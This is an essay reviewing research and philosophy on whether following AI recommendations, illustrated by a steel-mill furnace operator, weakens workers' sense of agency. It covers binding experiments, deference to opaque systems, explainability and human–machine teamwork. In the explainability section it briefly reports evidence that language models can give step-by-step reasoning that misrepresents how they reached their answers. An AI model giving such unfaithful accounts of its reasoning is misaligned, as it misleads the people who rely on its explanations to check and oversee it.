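In interviews afterwards, people who had heard the AI's reasons said that the decisions were still theirs. One admitted there had been "something of a hint" but said, "I felt that the authorship was mine." This seems to contradict the idea that following a machine weakens the sense of having decided. The evidence is thin, though. Venerina and colleagues interviewed 20 people from each of the three groups under influence, and they offer the quotations as illustrations, not as systematic findings. The experiment included no rating of agency.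 People who heard bare verdicts mostly dismissed them, so this group provides little evidence about how it feels to follow an AI that gives no reasons. One participant in the group with the actors also described following the majority as "still my own decision", so the experience is not unique to AI.

| Study | What it varied | Varied the reasons people heard? | Measured the sense of agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
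| Barlas and Obhi | Number of buttons | No | Binding |
| Caspar and colleagues | Orders or free choice | No | Binding and rated responsibility |
| Barlas | Free choice, or instructions from a person or robot | No | Binding and rated control |
| Wen and colleagues | Hidden help and delay | No | Rated control |
| Venerina and colleagues | AI with or without reasons, or a human majority | Yes | Interviews only |

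It is plausible that opacity itself weakens the sense of agency, but these studies did not test that. They support the narrower claim that people feel less in control when they carry out an action that someone else has picked.

### A button that does nothing

People can feel in control of something they do not control. Suppose the mill puts an "Apply" button next to the recommendation. The operator believes that pressing it lowers the temperature in zone 3, but the software lowers it ten seconds later whether or not anyone presses the button. The operator presses the button, the temperature falls, and the operator feels responsible for the change.

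Actual control depends on what would have happened otherwise. One measure of it is how often the temperature falls when the operator presses the button, minus how often it falls when the operator does not. This might be 100% − 0% (full control) for a working button, but it is 100% − 100% (no control) for the button at the mill. A conscientious operator who presses the button every time sees only the first figure, which is the same for both buttons.

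Toida cites research by Wegner and Wheatley that can explain the illusion. They found that people tend to infer that they caused something if they thought of it beforehand, if what happened fits the thought, and if no other cause stands out. All three conditions hold for the operator. The recommendation may also add to the illusion. In another experiment by Wegner and colleagues, which Didion and colleagues describe, participants kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through the sleeves of a smock, so that the other person's arms looked like their own. Participants reported some control over those arms, particularly when they heard each movement announced in advance. A screen that displays "lower zone 3 by 12 °C" just before zone 3 cools might have a similar effect.

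Some designers might defend such a button. Pagliari and colleagues write that illusions of control are common when people work with automated systems, and that an illusion could keep operators engaged and readier to notice errors or take over in an emergency, though this benefit has to be weighed against obvious ethical questions. At the mill, the ethical objection seems stronger than the defence, because the operator would feel responsible, and be held responsible, for a change they had no power to prevent. Zone 3 would cool even if they decided against the change and did not press the button.

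Operators can also feel less control than they have. Suppose the button works, and nothing changes until the operator presses it. The temperature then takes twenty minutes to fall, while the software adjusts several other zones. The operator can stop any change to zone 3 but may still feel that the system is running the furnace. The Uber and Lyft drivers who felt powerless despite having a working pause button were in a similar position. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) cites evidence that people's sense of agency tends to fall when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control stays the same. Barlas's results do not fit this neatly, since describing the robot as autonomous made no difference, and people who found it more human-like reported more control.

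A company that wants to know whether its operators have control therefore has to check what happens when an operator declines a recommendation, because it cannot find out by asking operators how they feel or by measuring binding.

### From the laboratory to the job

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, who pressed keys for perhaps half an hour in tasks that required no expertise. A furnace operator has spent years learning the trade and may then follow recommendations every few minutes for years.

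The laboratory concept of agency is also narrower than what workers usually mean by control. In *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues (2022) distinguish the sense of agency that accompanies a particular voluntary movement and its effect, such as lifting a weight, from beliefs about what one is able to do, such as "I could lift that". For this reason they leave music recommendations out of their review. An operator who says "I don't run this furnace any more" is expressing a belief about the job, which estimates of the delay after a keystroke would not measure.

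The findings about choice probably carry over to single decisions, since they appear in both ratings and binding and in several different tasks. How the effects build up over time is much less clear. As operators learn when the system is reliable, its results become more predictable and felt control may recover. Alternatively, they may gradually stop considering alternatives and feel less involved each year. Pagliari and colleagues link a reduced sense of agency to disengagement, and mention a study in which drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake in an emergency. That study is evidence about attention, though, and the link to agency is partly their hypothesis.

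*Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) studied a task a little closer to office work. It compared three ways of replying to email: without AI, by writing a prompt for an AI, and by answering questions that an AI had generated. People reported less agency and less control when answering the AI's questions than with either of the other methods. The effects were large, although the reported statistics imply only about 12 participants. AI assistance alone evidently does not explain the result, because people felt more agency when they wrote the prompt. The difference may lie in who decided what the reply should deal with, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of not understanding the AI.

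Research on actual jobs has so far addressed a different question. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI is more likely to affect the tasks that workers find meaningful. They surveyed 202 workers in the United States about 171 tasks the workers knew well. The 33 questions about each task covered, among other things, whether workers were free to decide how to do it. The language model GPT-4o then imitated such workers to rate 10,131 tasks across 512 occupations.

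Ranjit and colleagues used patents to estimate which tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that current or near-term systems could plausibly perform them or greatly speed them up. They compared 3,179 computer-based tasks with likely exposure to 2,349 without it. The exposed tasks scored higher on freedom, happiness and creativity, contrary to the common view that AI mainly takes over routine chores. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness and personal contact.

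Most of these ratings came from a language model, and the evidence that it can stand in for workers is mixed. Adding the model to the human raters raised agreement from 0.634 to 0.742 on a standard scale. But when Ranjit and colleagues randomly shuffled the model's ratings, they still got nearly three-quarters of that improvement. Better support comes from repeating the analysis with human ratings alone, which reproduced the result for freedom but not for creativity.

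Ranjit and colleagues also asked workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like. Workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers emphasized politeness, strictness and imagination more. A strict system would presumably make it harder to do things differently, so the developers' preference could add to the pressure on workers to comply.

The study suggests that workers currently have a good deal of freedom in many of the tasks AI is likely to reach, and that they could lose it. It does not show that AI reduces anyone's autonomy, because a patent can mark a task as exposed even if nobody doing it has ever used AI, and the survey did not compare workers before and after their employer introduced a system. The survey also concentrated on computer-based jobs, so it provides little evidence about furnace work.

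## Understanding, deference and acting for one's own reasons

An operator can feel in control of a decision and still have contributed little to it. For example, an operator might approve "lower zone 3 by 12 °C" without knowing the reason. Whether that operator has really decided anything is a philosophical question, and measuring how much control the operator feels cannot settle it. Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that such a person acts as an instrument of the AI system.

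### The argument from reasons

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To exercise agency, a person must act for reasons that they know and can assess.
2. An opaque recommendation gives the person no reason to act except that the AI said so.
3. Therefore, a person who approves an opaque recommendation is not exercising their own agency.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that people act as agents when they originate their actions instead of following impulses. For example, someone who gives money to a friend acts as an agent if they see that the friend is in need and think it important to help friends who are. *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, a 2025 article about social media, similarly holds that autonomy requires the capacity to act for considerations that really count in favour of an action and that fit the person's commitments and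 plans.

Brand and Nannini apply the idea to a bank employee who decides on loans. Normally the employee looks at an applicant's income and debts, and lends on the principle that loans should go to people who can repay them. An employee who approves whatever an opaque model recommends has no such reasons to offer, and Brand and Nannini call the approval arbitrary. If the employee could see which data supported the recommendation, they could check the recommendation against their principle and adopt the reasons as their own or reject them.

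Whether the employee has reasons for a decision also matters to the applicant. On Korsgaard's view, moral duties hold between people who could change places and who give each other reasons. An applicant who demands fair treatment accepts that the employee could demand the same if their roles were reversed. An AI system cannot change places with an applicant, so the employee has to give the reasons and must therefore have some.

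The argument fits the furnace operator less well than the bank employee who approves everything. If the zone temperatures and the look of the slabs also suggest that zone 3 is too hot, the operator has a reason to cool it and lacks only a reason to choose 12 degrees over 8. The argument then applies only to the part of the decision the operator could not have reached alone.

### Doctors, maps and thermometers

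The first premise seems too broad. People constantly rely on things they do not understand, and if this made them mere instruments, hardly anyone would ever exercise agency. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) notes that we trust doctors, lawyers and auditors, often without knowing any of their exact reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) gives the examples of trusting a compass and trusting an engineer when crossing a bridge. The furnace operator likewise relies on thermometers without needing to know how they work.

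Thermometers and paper maps are weaker counterexamples than they look, though, because they only provide information and leave the user to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A route planner is more like the furnace screen, since it recommends a turn much as the screen recommends a setting.

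Doctors are harder to dismiss as a counterexample, because they prescribe treatments as well as diagnosing illnesses. A patient who takes a tablet on a doctor's advice surely acts for a reason, since the patient wants to get well and has grounds to think the doctor knows how. Lange points out that others can partly reconstruct a human expert's reasoning, and may notice when it is incoherent or breaches professional standards. Many AI systems lack such clues, so their bad advice is harder to detect, but that does not show that deferring is incompatible with agency.

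The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Agents need reasons they can assess, but these can be reasons to trust the source of the advice.

### Is "the AI said so" a reason?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz studied how someone's say-so can be a reason to act. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates his theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. Raz calls a reason like this rule opaque, because even a complete statement of it does not show what is good about the action it supports. Members may still have good reason to comply, since the club runs better when the board manages the marina. "The AI said so" could be a good reason in the same way, if there are grounds for relying on the AI.

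A good track record would provide such grounds. According to the track-record argument, which Lange discusses, someone who knows that a source reliably outperforms them should adopt its verdicts outright, because mixing in their own judgment would lower their accuracy. Suppose the operator and the software disagree about 100 slabs. One of them is right each time, and the software is right about 80. These invented figures compare three ways of handling the disagreements:

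| What the operator does | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 80 |
| Overrides it on a random half of the slabs | 50 |
| Overrides it only on 10 slabs where something looks wrong | 86 |

The last row assumes that the software is wrong about 8 of those 10 slabs. The operator gets these 8 right by overriding, and another 78 right by following the software on the rest. Deferring works better than overriding at random, but not as well as knowing when to override. Whether workers' overrides improve results in practice is an empirical question.

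An operator who knew that the software had been right on 80 of 100 disputed slabs would have a real reason to follow it, so the second premise is false as a general claim. But many workers do not know the record. The operator sees how each slab turned out, but not how it would have turned out at a different setting, and the supplier's test results may never reach the control room. Raz himself held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard" (quoted by Placani).

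A worker who knows the software's overall record may still be unable to tell whether the present case is typical. The software could be right about 76 of 80 slabs of ordinary thickness but only 4 of 20 thin ones, for a total of 80 out of 100. An operator who knew only the total would trust the advice just as much for thin slabs, where it is usually wrong.

Workers may also have to justify their decisions to someone else. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes the current aim of explainable AI as enabling people to explain the decisions they based on a system. Telling a loan applicant that the model is usually right explains why the bank trusts it, but not what counted against the application. This argument is strongest when the decision is about a person. If the decision is about a slab of steel, the worker might only have to satisfy a shift supervisor, who might accept that the software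 had been right all month.

### Following a better judge

A defender of the argument could concede that an AI's track record is a reason to follow its recommendations and still deny that workers who act on that reason exercise their own agency. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff took a similarly strict view of political authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that people must act on their own moral assessment in every case, so it is always wrong to obey a command because someone issued it.

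In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers Wolff with the normal justification thesis, that a person normally has authority over someone who would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz adds that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. He also argues that authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct.

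Raz's theory concerns human authorities, but it can be extended to the mill's software. The operator wants steel that rolls well. If the software was designed for the same goal and achieves it better than the operator would alone, following it lets the operator act on their own reasons. If it was designed to save gas, following it serves the employer's reasons, which the operator may share only in part. An operator who does not know the software's aim cannot tell which is the case. The mill could disclose that aim even if nobody could explain how the software calculates its recommendations.

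Raz also argues that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was supposed to take into account and leaves other reasons in force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction to do one task may override the thought that another would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous.

An opaque recommendation does not show whether the software has already considered what the user knows. Suppose the operator notices that the next slab is thin. If the software has already allowed for this, lowering the temperature further would count the same fact twice, but if it has not, ignoring the thickness would waste useful information. The operator cannot tell which is the case from the figure of 12 degrees. Lange warns that users impressed by a system's success may assume it has already considered whatever they know.

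Placani doubts that people can always establish whether Raz's conditions hold, partly because they may have no way to weigh getting a better result against deciding for themselves. This could be a serious difficulty for someone whose job is to judge furnaces. Placani also argues that acting on a false belief about an authority may be excusable without being justified. On this view, an operator who reasonably but wrongly trusted the software would have an excuse for the cold steel, but not a justification.

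Despite these difficulties, Raz's view shows that the argument's conclusion does not hold for every opaque recommendation. A worker who has good grounds for thinking that a system serves their aims better than they could alone exercises agency in deciding to rely on it. Saving effort can also be a good reason to rely on a system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. They suggest that people consider handing some work to an opaque system when they would otherwise have too little judgment left for what matters and have no better alternative. An operator dealing with two faults at once might sensibly let the software set zone 3.

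The charge that a worker is merely an instrument fits better when nobody decided to defer to the AI. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, contrasts facing a major life choice as one's own with drifting into it through inertia. An operator who has accepted hundreds of recommendations with one keystroke each may have drifted into deference in a similar way.

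### A nurse, a driver and a broken sensor

Lange proposes a compromise, in which an AI's output adds to a person's own reasons without replacing them. In practice, the person defers to a system of proven reliability unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
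- The person has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to full deference than Lange's description suggests, because a user who finds none of these conditions simply follows the system. But a busy worker could at least apply this test. Lange thinks that few current AI systems are reliable enough to justify this default, and that narrow medical imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

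Suppose a nurse is about to give a patient a drug when the screen recommends withholding it because it interacts with another drug. The nurse does not know how the interaction works or why the software rates it as severe. But the purpose of withholding the drug is clear, the alert names both drugs, and a pharmacist can check it. If the patient has taken the two together for years without trouble, the software may not have that information, so the nurse has a reason to call the pharmacist before deciding. A nurse who withholds the drug while checking is hardly an instrument of the software, though one who dismisses or obeys every alert without reading it might be. The nurse must also answer to the patient and the prescribing doctor, and "the computer flagged it" would be a weak justification if the patient went without a drug they needed.

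A driver whose route planner recommends leaving the motorway may know even less about the reason, but the argument from reasons is weakest here. The driver chose the destination and knows that the planner is designed to save time, and a mistake usually does little harm. A driver who sees that the recommended road is flooded has an obvious reason to ignore the planner. But a driver who delivers parcels for a company that penalises detours has to justify any detour to a manager who cannot see the flood, and may therefore follow the recommendation despite having good reason to reject it.

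Suppose the zone 3 sensor at the mill is broken and reads 15 degrees too high. The software recommends lowering the temperature by 12 degrees, although the zone is already slightly too cold. If a maintenance worker has told the operator about the sensor, Lange's fourth condition probably applies and the operator should not simply defer. But the operator still does not know whether the recommendation depends on that sensor or the software has corrected for the fault. Even a list of the readings behind the recommendation would help.

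If nobody has noticed the fault, none of the four conditions gives the operator a warning. The software's good record seems to support following its recommendation, but the steel comes out cold. The operator had a reason to accept the recommendation, so the argument from reasons does not explain what went wrong. The operator needed some sign that the day was unusual, such as a reading that did not fit the neighbouring zones or a slab that looked too dark.

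### Which kind of understanding matters

A worker can understand the model (how it turns readings into recommendations), a particular output (why it recommends 12 degrees for this slab), or when to distrust the system. An operator who has learned that the software does badly with thin slabs knows something about when to distrust it, perhaps without understanding the model or the output.

The argument from reasons does not require the worker to understand the model. The bank employee needs to know that the applicant's debts are too high, and could assess that reason without knowing how the model works. Brand and Nannini ask that the worker understand the particular output, and the employee does need this to give the applicant a reason. But where the worker mainly has to get a good result, knowing when to distrust the system may be enough to make deference a reasoned choice. Even this may require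 some understanding of the output, as when the operator has to find out whether the recommendation relied on the broken sensor.

Wood and Rebera defend the responsible use of opaque systems on similar grounds. They compare a skilled user to an animal handler who can tell from subtle cues what an animal is likely to do. In their view, training partly means learning what a system can do, when it is reliable and how to recognize when it is nearing its limits. They say no one should deploy a system without at least a minimal understanding of how it functions and what mistakes it might make. Their argument is philosophical and mainly concerns military commanders, and they do not test whether people can learn to read an opaque system in this way.

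There is some reason to doubt this, because an animal handler gets quick feedback from an animal that changes slowly, whereas a furnace takes a long time to respond and several things affect the steel at once. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. The operator's sense of when to distrust the software could go out of date just as quickly, especially if nobody mentions the update.

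### The legal case against explainability

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object to using explanations to help workers understand particular outputs. They examine why the law requires people to give reasons and identify four purposes: to improve decisions, to help people contest them, to respect the agency of everyone involved, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations of AI outputs largely fail to serve the first three. A judge who has to write down reasons may think more slowly and carefully, but a model computes its output the same way whether or not someone will explain it later. Most technical explanations only approximate how the model reached its result, and a person without training may struggle to use them to contest a decision. They also question whether a machine can acknowledge a person's autonomy.

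Their objection is mainly about systems that replace a human decision-maker, so it applies only partly to the mill, where the furnace operator still decides. Having to give reasons could make the operator more careful, but the mill requires a written reason only for refusals, so an operator who accepts every recommendation never has to consider why.

The fourth purpose raises a problem for the operator. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that explanations may give a system too much authority by making people trust it whether or not it deserves trust. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and evidence that language models can produce step-by-step reasoning that misrepresents how they reached their answers. Brand and Nannini share some of this concern. They accept that explanations can support agency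 only if they represent the system truthfully. They also accept that studies often find no improvement in users' understanding, which is a separate question from whether explanations improve decisions.

An explanation can also do little for someone who has no power to act on it. In *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, Adenuga and Dodge (2023) regard explanation as only one possible first step towards agency and suggest combining it with controls that let users make meaningful changes.

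Whether an explanation gives workers their own reason to act depends largely on whether they can check it. Suppose the screen lists thinner slabs further up the line as the reason for the 12-degree reduction. The operator can look at the slabs and, if they are thinner, has a good reason to lower the temperature, even if the software relied on something else. If the screen gives "historical furnace patterns" as the reason, the operator has nothing to check and is still deferring to the software.

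## How working with a machine differs from working with colleagues

Furnace operators also take advice from people without always hearing the reasons. If a senior colleague looks at the screen and suggests lowering zone 3 by 12 °C, the operator may understand the figure no better than if it came from the software, and may enter the same setting. But the operator can discuss it with the colleague first. It is harder to establish whether working with a person also makes the operator feel more agency, because experiments with human and machine partners have produced conflicting results.

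### What makes work teamwork

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out conditions for shared cooperative activity in a 1992 article. When two people paint a house together, each is committed to painting it jointly, adjusts to what the other is doing, and is prepared to help the other if needed. Their plans also have to fit together, so they must settle on a colour if one wants red and the other blue. They do not need the same motive, since one may want a nicer house and the other only the money.

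In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues used similar conditions to ask what would make a machine a "team player". In their account, members of a team agree to work towards shared goals, and can predict one another's actions and redirect one another as circumstances change. They also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions each can count on the others to have. Common ground breaks down easily, so good team members notice when someone seems confused and clear up the confusion.

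The furnace software only partly meets these conditions. The operator may learn to predict its figures with experience, and it may serve the operator's goal if its designers chose the same one. But the operator can redirect it only by typing in a different setting, and the screen doesn't show when the software lacks information that the operator has.

Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, describe such a gap in Intel's work on an AI assistant for manufacturing. The developers asked a worker to show the camera a bearing. He had already demonstrated his whole task to the cameras many times, so he hesitated and asked, "don't you guys already know what this looks like?" Nobody had told him that the developers had started training a new model that needed to recognise objects. The assistant neither detected the misunderstanding nor resolved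 it. The developers later added on-screen messages explaining such changes, and workers reported less confusion.

### Asking, adapting, persuading and taking the blame

An operator who doubts a colleague's advice can ask, "Why 12 and not 8?", and then, "Did you allow for the thin slabs?" The second question matters more, because it concerns the operator's own worry. A fixed display shows the same information whatever the operator is worried about. The colleague may just say "trust me" or make up a reason afterwards, but the operator will often recognise a poor answer and can ask someone else who knows how the colleague works.

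Colleagues also adapt to each other. After a few months, the colleague may know that the operator prefers small changes, and the operator may know that the colleague worries too much about overheating. With software, the worker tends to do most of the adapting. When the Intel developers explained that their speech model relied on phrases meaning "right now", a worker offered to say such phrases on purpose and asked for a list. Watkins and colleagues present this as a success in building trust, which it may well have been, but the worker was also offering to change how he talked to suit a machine. Developers can adapt software too, for example by retraining it on operators' refusals, but that would take weeks and might fit the average operator better than this one.

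A colleague can also change their mind. If the operator points out that the next slab is thin, the colleague might suggest 8 degrees instead, or explain why 12 is still right. Either way, the operator has contributed to the decision. An operator who refuses the software's recommendation changes one setting, but the software calculates the next recommendation in the same way. The operator's written reason for refusing goes to a manager, who might not read it.

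If an operator follows a colleague's advice and the steel comes out cold, the colleague will probably share the blame and may lose some standing in the control room. Colleagues therefore have a reason to be careful and to admit uncertainty. Software has no standing to lose, and its developers are not in the control room, so the blame may fall on an operator who had little power over the decision.

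Workers may even blame themselves. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people played a game with a partner, and it was unclear who had caused the result. The more they thought a robot partner could do things like remember and plan, the less they attributed the result to it. The paper suggests that they may have attributed it to themselves instead. This pattern did not appear with a human or computer partner, so it is uncertain whether an operator who admired the furnace software would react this way.

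All these differences depend on the colleague being reasonably good. A supervisor who gives no reasons, never listens and blames subordinates offers the operator no more than the screen does. An expert who emails instructions from head office may not offer much more.

### Experiments with human and machine partners

Psychologists have tested whether people feel less agency when their partner is a machine. Many of these experiments rely on intentional binding, but researchers dispute its connection to agency.

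In the experiment that started this line of research, Obhi and Hall (2011) had two people press a key together. According to the review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, whoever pressed first caused a tone 200 milliseconds later, and the other person then pressed as quickly as possible. Both people showed binding, though they differed in how strongly they felt they had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall proposed that people who act together automatically form a "we" identity.

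Their companion paper, *Sense of agency in joint action* (2011), compared human and computer partners. In the human version, a participant sat next to someone secretly working for the experimenters, with a curtain between them. Both pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone always followed the participant's press by 200 milliseconds. A coloured signal then told the participant whose press had supposedly caused the tone. Binding occurred whichever person the signal indicated. When a computer replaced the human partner, binding never occurred, even if participants believed they had caused the tone themselves.

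This result is surprising because in most binding experiments a person presses a key and a computer produces the tone, and binding usually occurs. If the result is reliable, the explanation must be that the computer was a partner that might have acted instead of the person.

A later experiment separated the partner's behaviour from what people believed about the partner. Pairs of people moved linked handles through which they could feel each other's force, and the experimenters sometimes secretly replaced one person with a robot. Participants showed stronger binding when their partner was human, but rated their own contribution higher when it was the robot.

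In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues asked people how much control they felt, rather than measuring binding. A balloon on a screen inflated towards a pin, and participants could stop it by tapping a cube. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it burst. In some rounds, a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and if it did, the participant lost no points. Participants then rated their control over the number of points they lost, from 1 to 8.

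In a second experiment, a faulty air pump took the robot's place, and it sometimes saved the balloon by breaking down. In a third, people played with the robot on one day and with another person on a different day. These are the average ratings for rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon:

| Possible helper | People analysed | Participant alone responsible | Helper might also stop the balloon |
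|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty air pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Robot or person | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 |

People felt less control in rounds when the robot could have acted but didn't. The drop did not differ significantly between the robot and the person, and there was no significant drop with the pump. Ciardo and colleagues think that people imagine what an intentional partner might do, and that this interferes with planning their own action.

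But the drop was only about 0.3 points, and no single experiment compared the robot with the pump. Participants' impressions of the robot, such as how lifelike or intelligent it seemed, did not correlate with how much control they felt, which fits poorly with an explanation based on intentions. Ciardo and colleagues also suggest that people may find it harder to see a computer program without a body as an intentional agent. If so, the furnace screen's effect may be closer to the pump's than to the robot's.

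Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, obtained a different result with 46 students. Each student held a motorised arm that controlled a cursor, and used it to press one of two virtual buttons. The press caused a tone after a short delay. They did this alone, with another student, or with a computer. When they shared control, the cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, and the arm pulled each student towards it.

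The students' average estimates of the delay did not differ significantly between the three conditions, contrary to what Woolford and Suzuki had predicted. But the students' average ratings of agency differed greatly, from 2.57 alone to 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer, on a scale from −3 to +3.

The average for pairs of students combines those who felt in control with those who did not. In 17 of 22 pairs, one student led the movements more consistently than chance would predict. Leaders tended to report more agency than followers and showed stronger binding. The computer picked a button at random at the start of each trial and never changed its target, so students working with it were nearly always followers. Their low ratings may therefore have been due more to the computer's inflexibility than to its being a machine. An inflexible human partner might have had the same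 effect, but Woolford and Suzuki did not test one.

An experiment with a hidden human operator also suggests that the partner's behaviour matters. In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues had a person control a humanoid robot so that it moved with human timing. They told participants about this person in one session and said the robot was pre-programmed in another. Participants' time estimates did not differ between their own actions and their partner's in either session, or with an ordinary human partner. Navare and colleagues interpret this as a sign of joint agency, although finding no difference is fairly weak evidence. Based on brain recordings, people may also have disengaged from the task earlier with the robot.

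A machine's appearance and people's beliefs about it may still affect their sense of agency. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people did a task with a human, a humanoid robot or a bare motor. Their sense of agency was much lower with the motor than with the human, and higher with the robot than with the motor. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found that people felt some agency over a humanoid robot's actions, especially if they tended to credit robots with intentions. But *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency* reports no significant difference between watching a human and watching a non-human agent.

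Machine partners seem to reduce the sense of agency in some settings, but so do human partners. None of the partners in these experiments gave advice, so the results apply more to sharing control of an action than to following a recommendation.

### Commanding a person and commanding a computer

Taking part in a chain of command can weaken the sense of agency even when everyone in it is human. In *Action and perception in social contexts*, Pfister and colleagues (2014) had a leader press a button, which caused one effect. The leader's press also prompted a follower to press a second button, which caused another effect. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final effect.

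In a manuscript dated October 2026, Didion and colleagues describe two online experiments in which they replaced the follower with a computer. In the first, with 35 people analysed, a key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square moved that way. The second, with 47 people analysed, was the game with the ghost, in which the voice responded directly to the key press. Participants in this game showed binding for the computer's spoken response but not for the ghost's movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people lack an instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they give, whether to a computer or to a person.

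This conclusion is plausible but rests on comparing different studies, since neither experiment included a human follower. Didion and colleagues also corrected the estimates for the length of each interval in a way that brings the average error across all trials to about zero, so if people underestimated one interval after the correction, they had to overestimate another. The result therefore shows only that people felt the computer's response to be closer to their key press than the movement was to the response, not that they felt no agency over the movement. The uncorrected errors reportedly followed a similar pattern.

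Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in a review also called *Sense of agency in joint action*, find the same problem in human hierarchies more generally. People feel less agency when they follow orders, and leaders do not seem to feel agency over the results of their followers' actions. The review groups these hierarchies with human–machine partnerships because both disrupt the relationship between partners.

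Replacing the furnace software with a supervisor who issued the same figures might not restore the operator's sense of agency, because following a person's instructions could also reduce it.

### From "we-agency" to "interfered agency"

Silver and colleagues arranged the ways in which people experience agency around others on a continuum, from the most cooperative to the least. Pagliari and colleagues describe five kinds, here with examples from the mill:

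| Kind of agency | What the person experiences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| We-agency | Acting as one with a partner towards a common goal | Two operators handle a fault together and neither thinks about who did what |
| Shared agency | Acting together while keeping a sense of one's own part | The operator sets the zones while a colleague loads the slabs |
| Vicarious agency | Wrongly feeling that one caused what a partner did | The operator feels responsible for a change that a colleague made |
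| Violated agency | Wrongly feeling that a partner caused what one did | The operator credits a colleague with their own change |
| Interfered agency | Less agency because a partner is uncooperative or unpredictable, or the goals are unclear | A colleague keeps changing other zones without warning |

The continuum did not include people who act on a machine's decision. Pagliari and colleagues argue that their place on it depends on how opaque the machine is. People who work together have to predict what their partner will do and combine this with predictions about their own actions. Opacity makes this harder, so the system's actions interfere with the worker's own, which puts the worker near "interfered agency". Explaining the system's intentions should move the worker back towards "shared agency".

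Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that fits this idea. People report more shared control when a partner is predictable, and drivers can keep a strong sense of agency when an automated system shares their intention and drives well. In another experiment, people felt more in control when they received messages about what a system was about to do, but the messages did not explain why. The furnace software could be predictable and still opaque, so these results do not establish that opacity itself moves people along the continuum.

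Researchers also disagree about whether we-agency exists. Le Besnerais and colleagues accept that people can feel agency over a partner's actions, but find no evidence that their sense of individual agency merges into a collective one. In one experiment they cite, people who moved in synchrony felt that they influenced each other, yet their ratings of their own agency did not fall. Le Besnerais and colleagues recommend abandoning the concept of we-agency. They suggest instead that people have one sense of agency for themselves and another for their partner, and that losing one tends to weaken the other. This would explain why people in Obhi and Hall's experiment showed no binding even for their own key presses when their partner was a computer.

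Their account suggests that the operator's position as a follower could also explain any loss of agency at the furnace. If so, giving reasons for a recommendation might make little difference. Pagliari and colleagues, by contrast, would expect reasons to help, because they make the software easier to predict. An experiment could test both ideas by giving people the same advice from a person or a machine, with or without reasons, and with or without a chance to change it.

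### The dispute over "collaboration"

In *The forgotten teammate*, Begerowski, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) call a machine a teammate if its work and the human team members' work depend on each other and it acts with some independence. They conducted interviews, focus groups and site visits at ten construction companies and five manufacturers whose machines met both conditions. On one building site, a robot moved around drilling holes in the ceiling while workers drilled the walls. In some factories, a robot held a part overhead while people fastened it, and changed course if they moved.

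The furnace software is a tool under this definition because it cannot change a setting without the operator's approval. Removing the need for approval would make it more of a teammate but leave the operator with less to decide. The definition may suit studies of coordination, but it does not measure how much say a team's human members have.

Critics of the word "collaboration" object that it implies partners of similar status who can each form intentions and take responsibility. A machine may be fairly free to choose how to reach a goal, but people choose the goal, and their interests may differ from the worker's. Most AI "co-workers" will probably belong to the employer. For these critics, calling the furnace software a colleague would hide that it carries out the company's policy.

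The computer scientist Advait Sarkar objects for a different reason. He argues that calling AI a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose labour went into it, and he prefers to call it a tool or an instrument.

The critics are right about status, but the word "tool" can also mislead. A worker usually decides when to use a hammer, whereas the furnace software recommends settings that the operator has to respond to every few minutes. Describing who sets the goals, who can change the plan and who has to answer for it would be more informative than either word.

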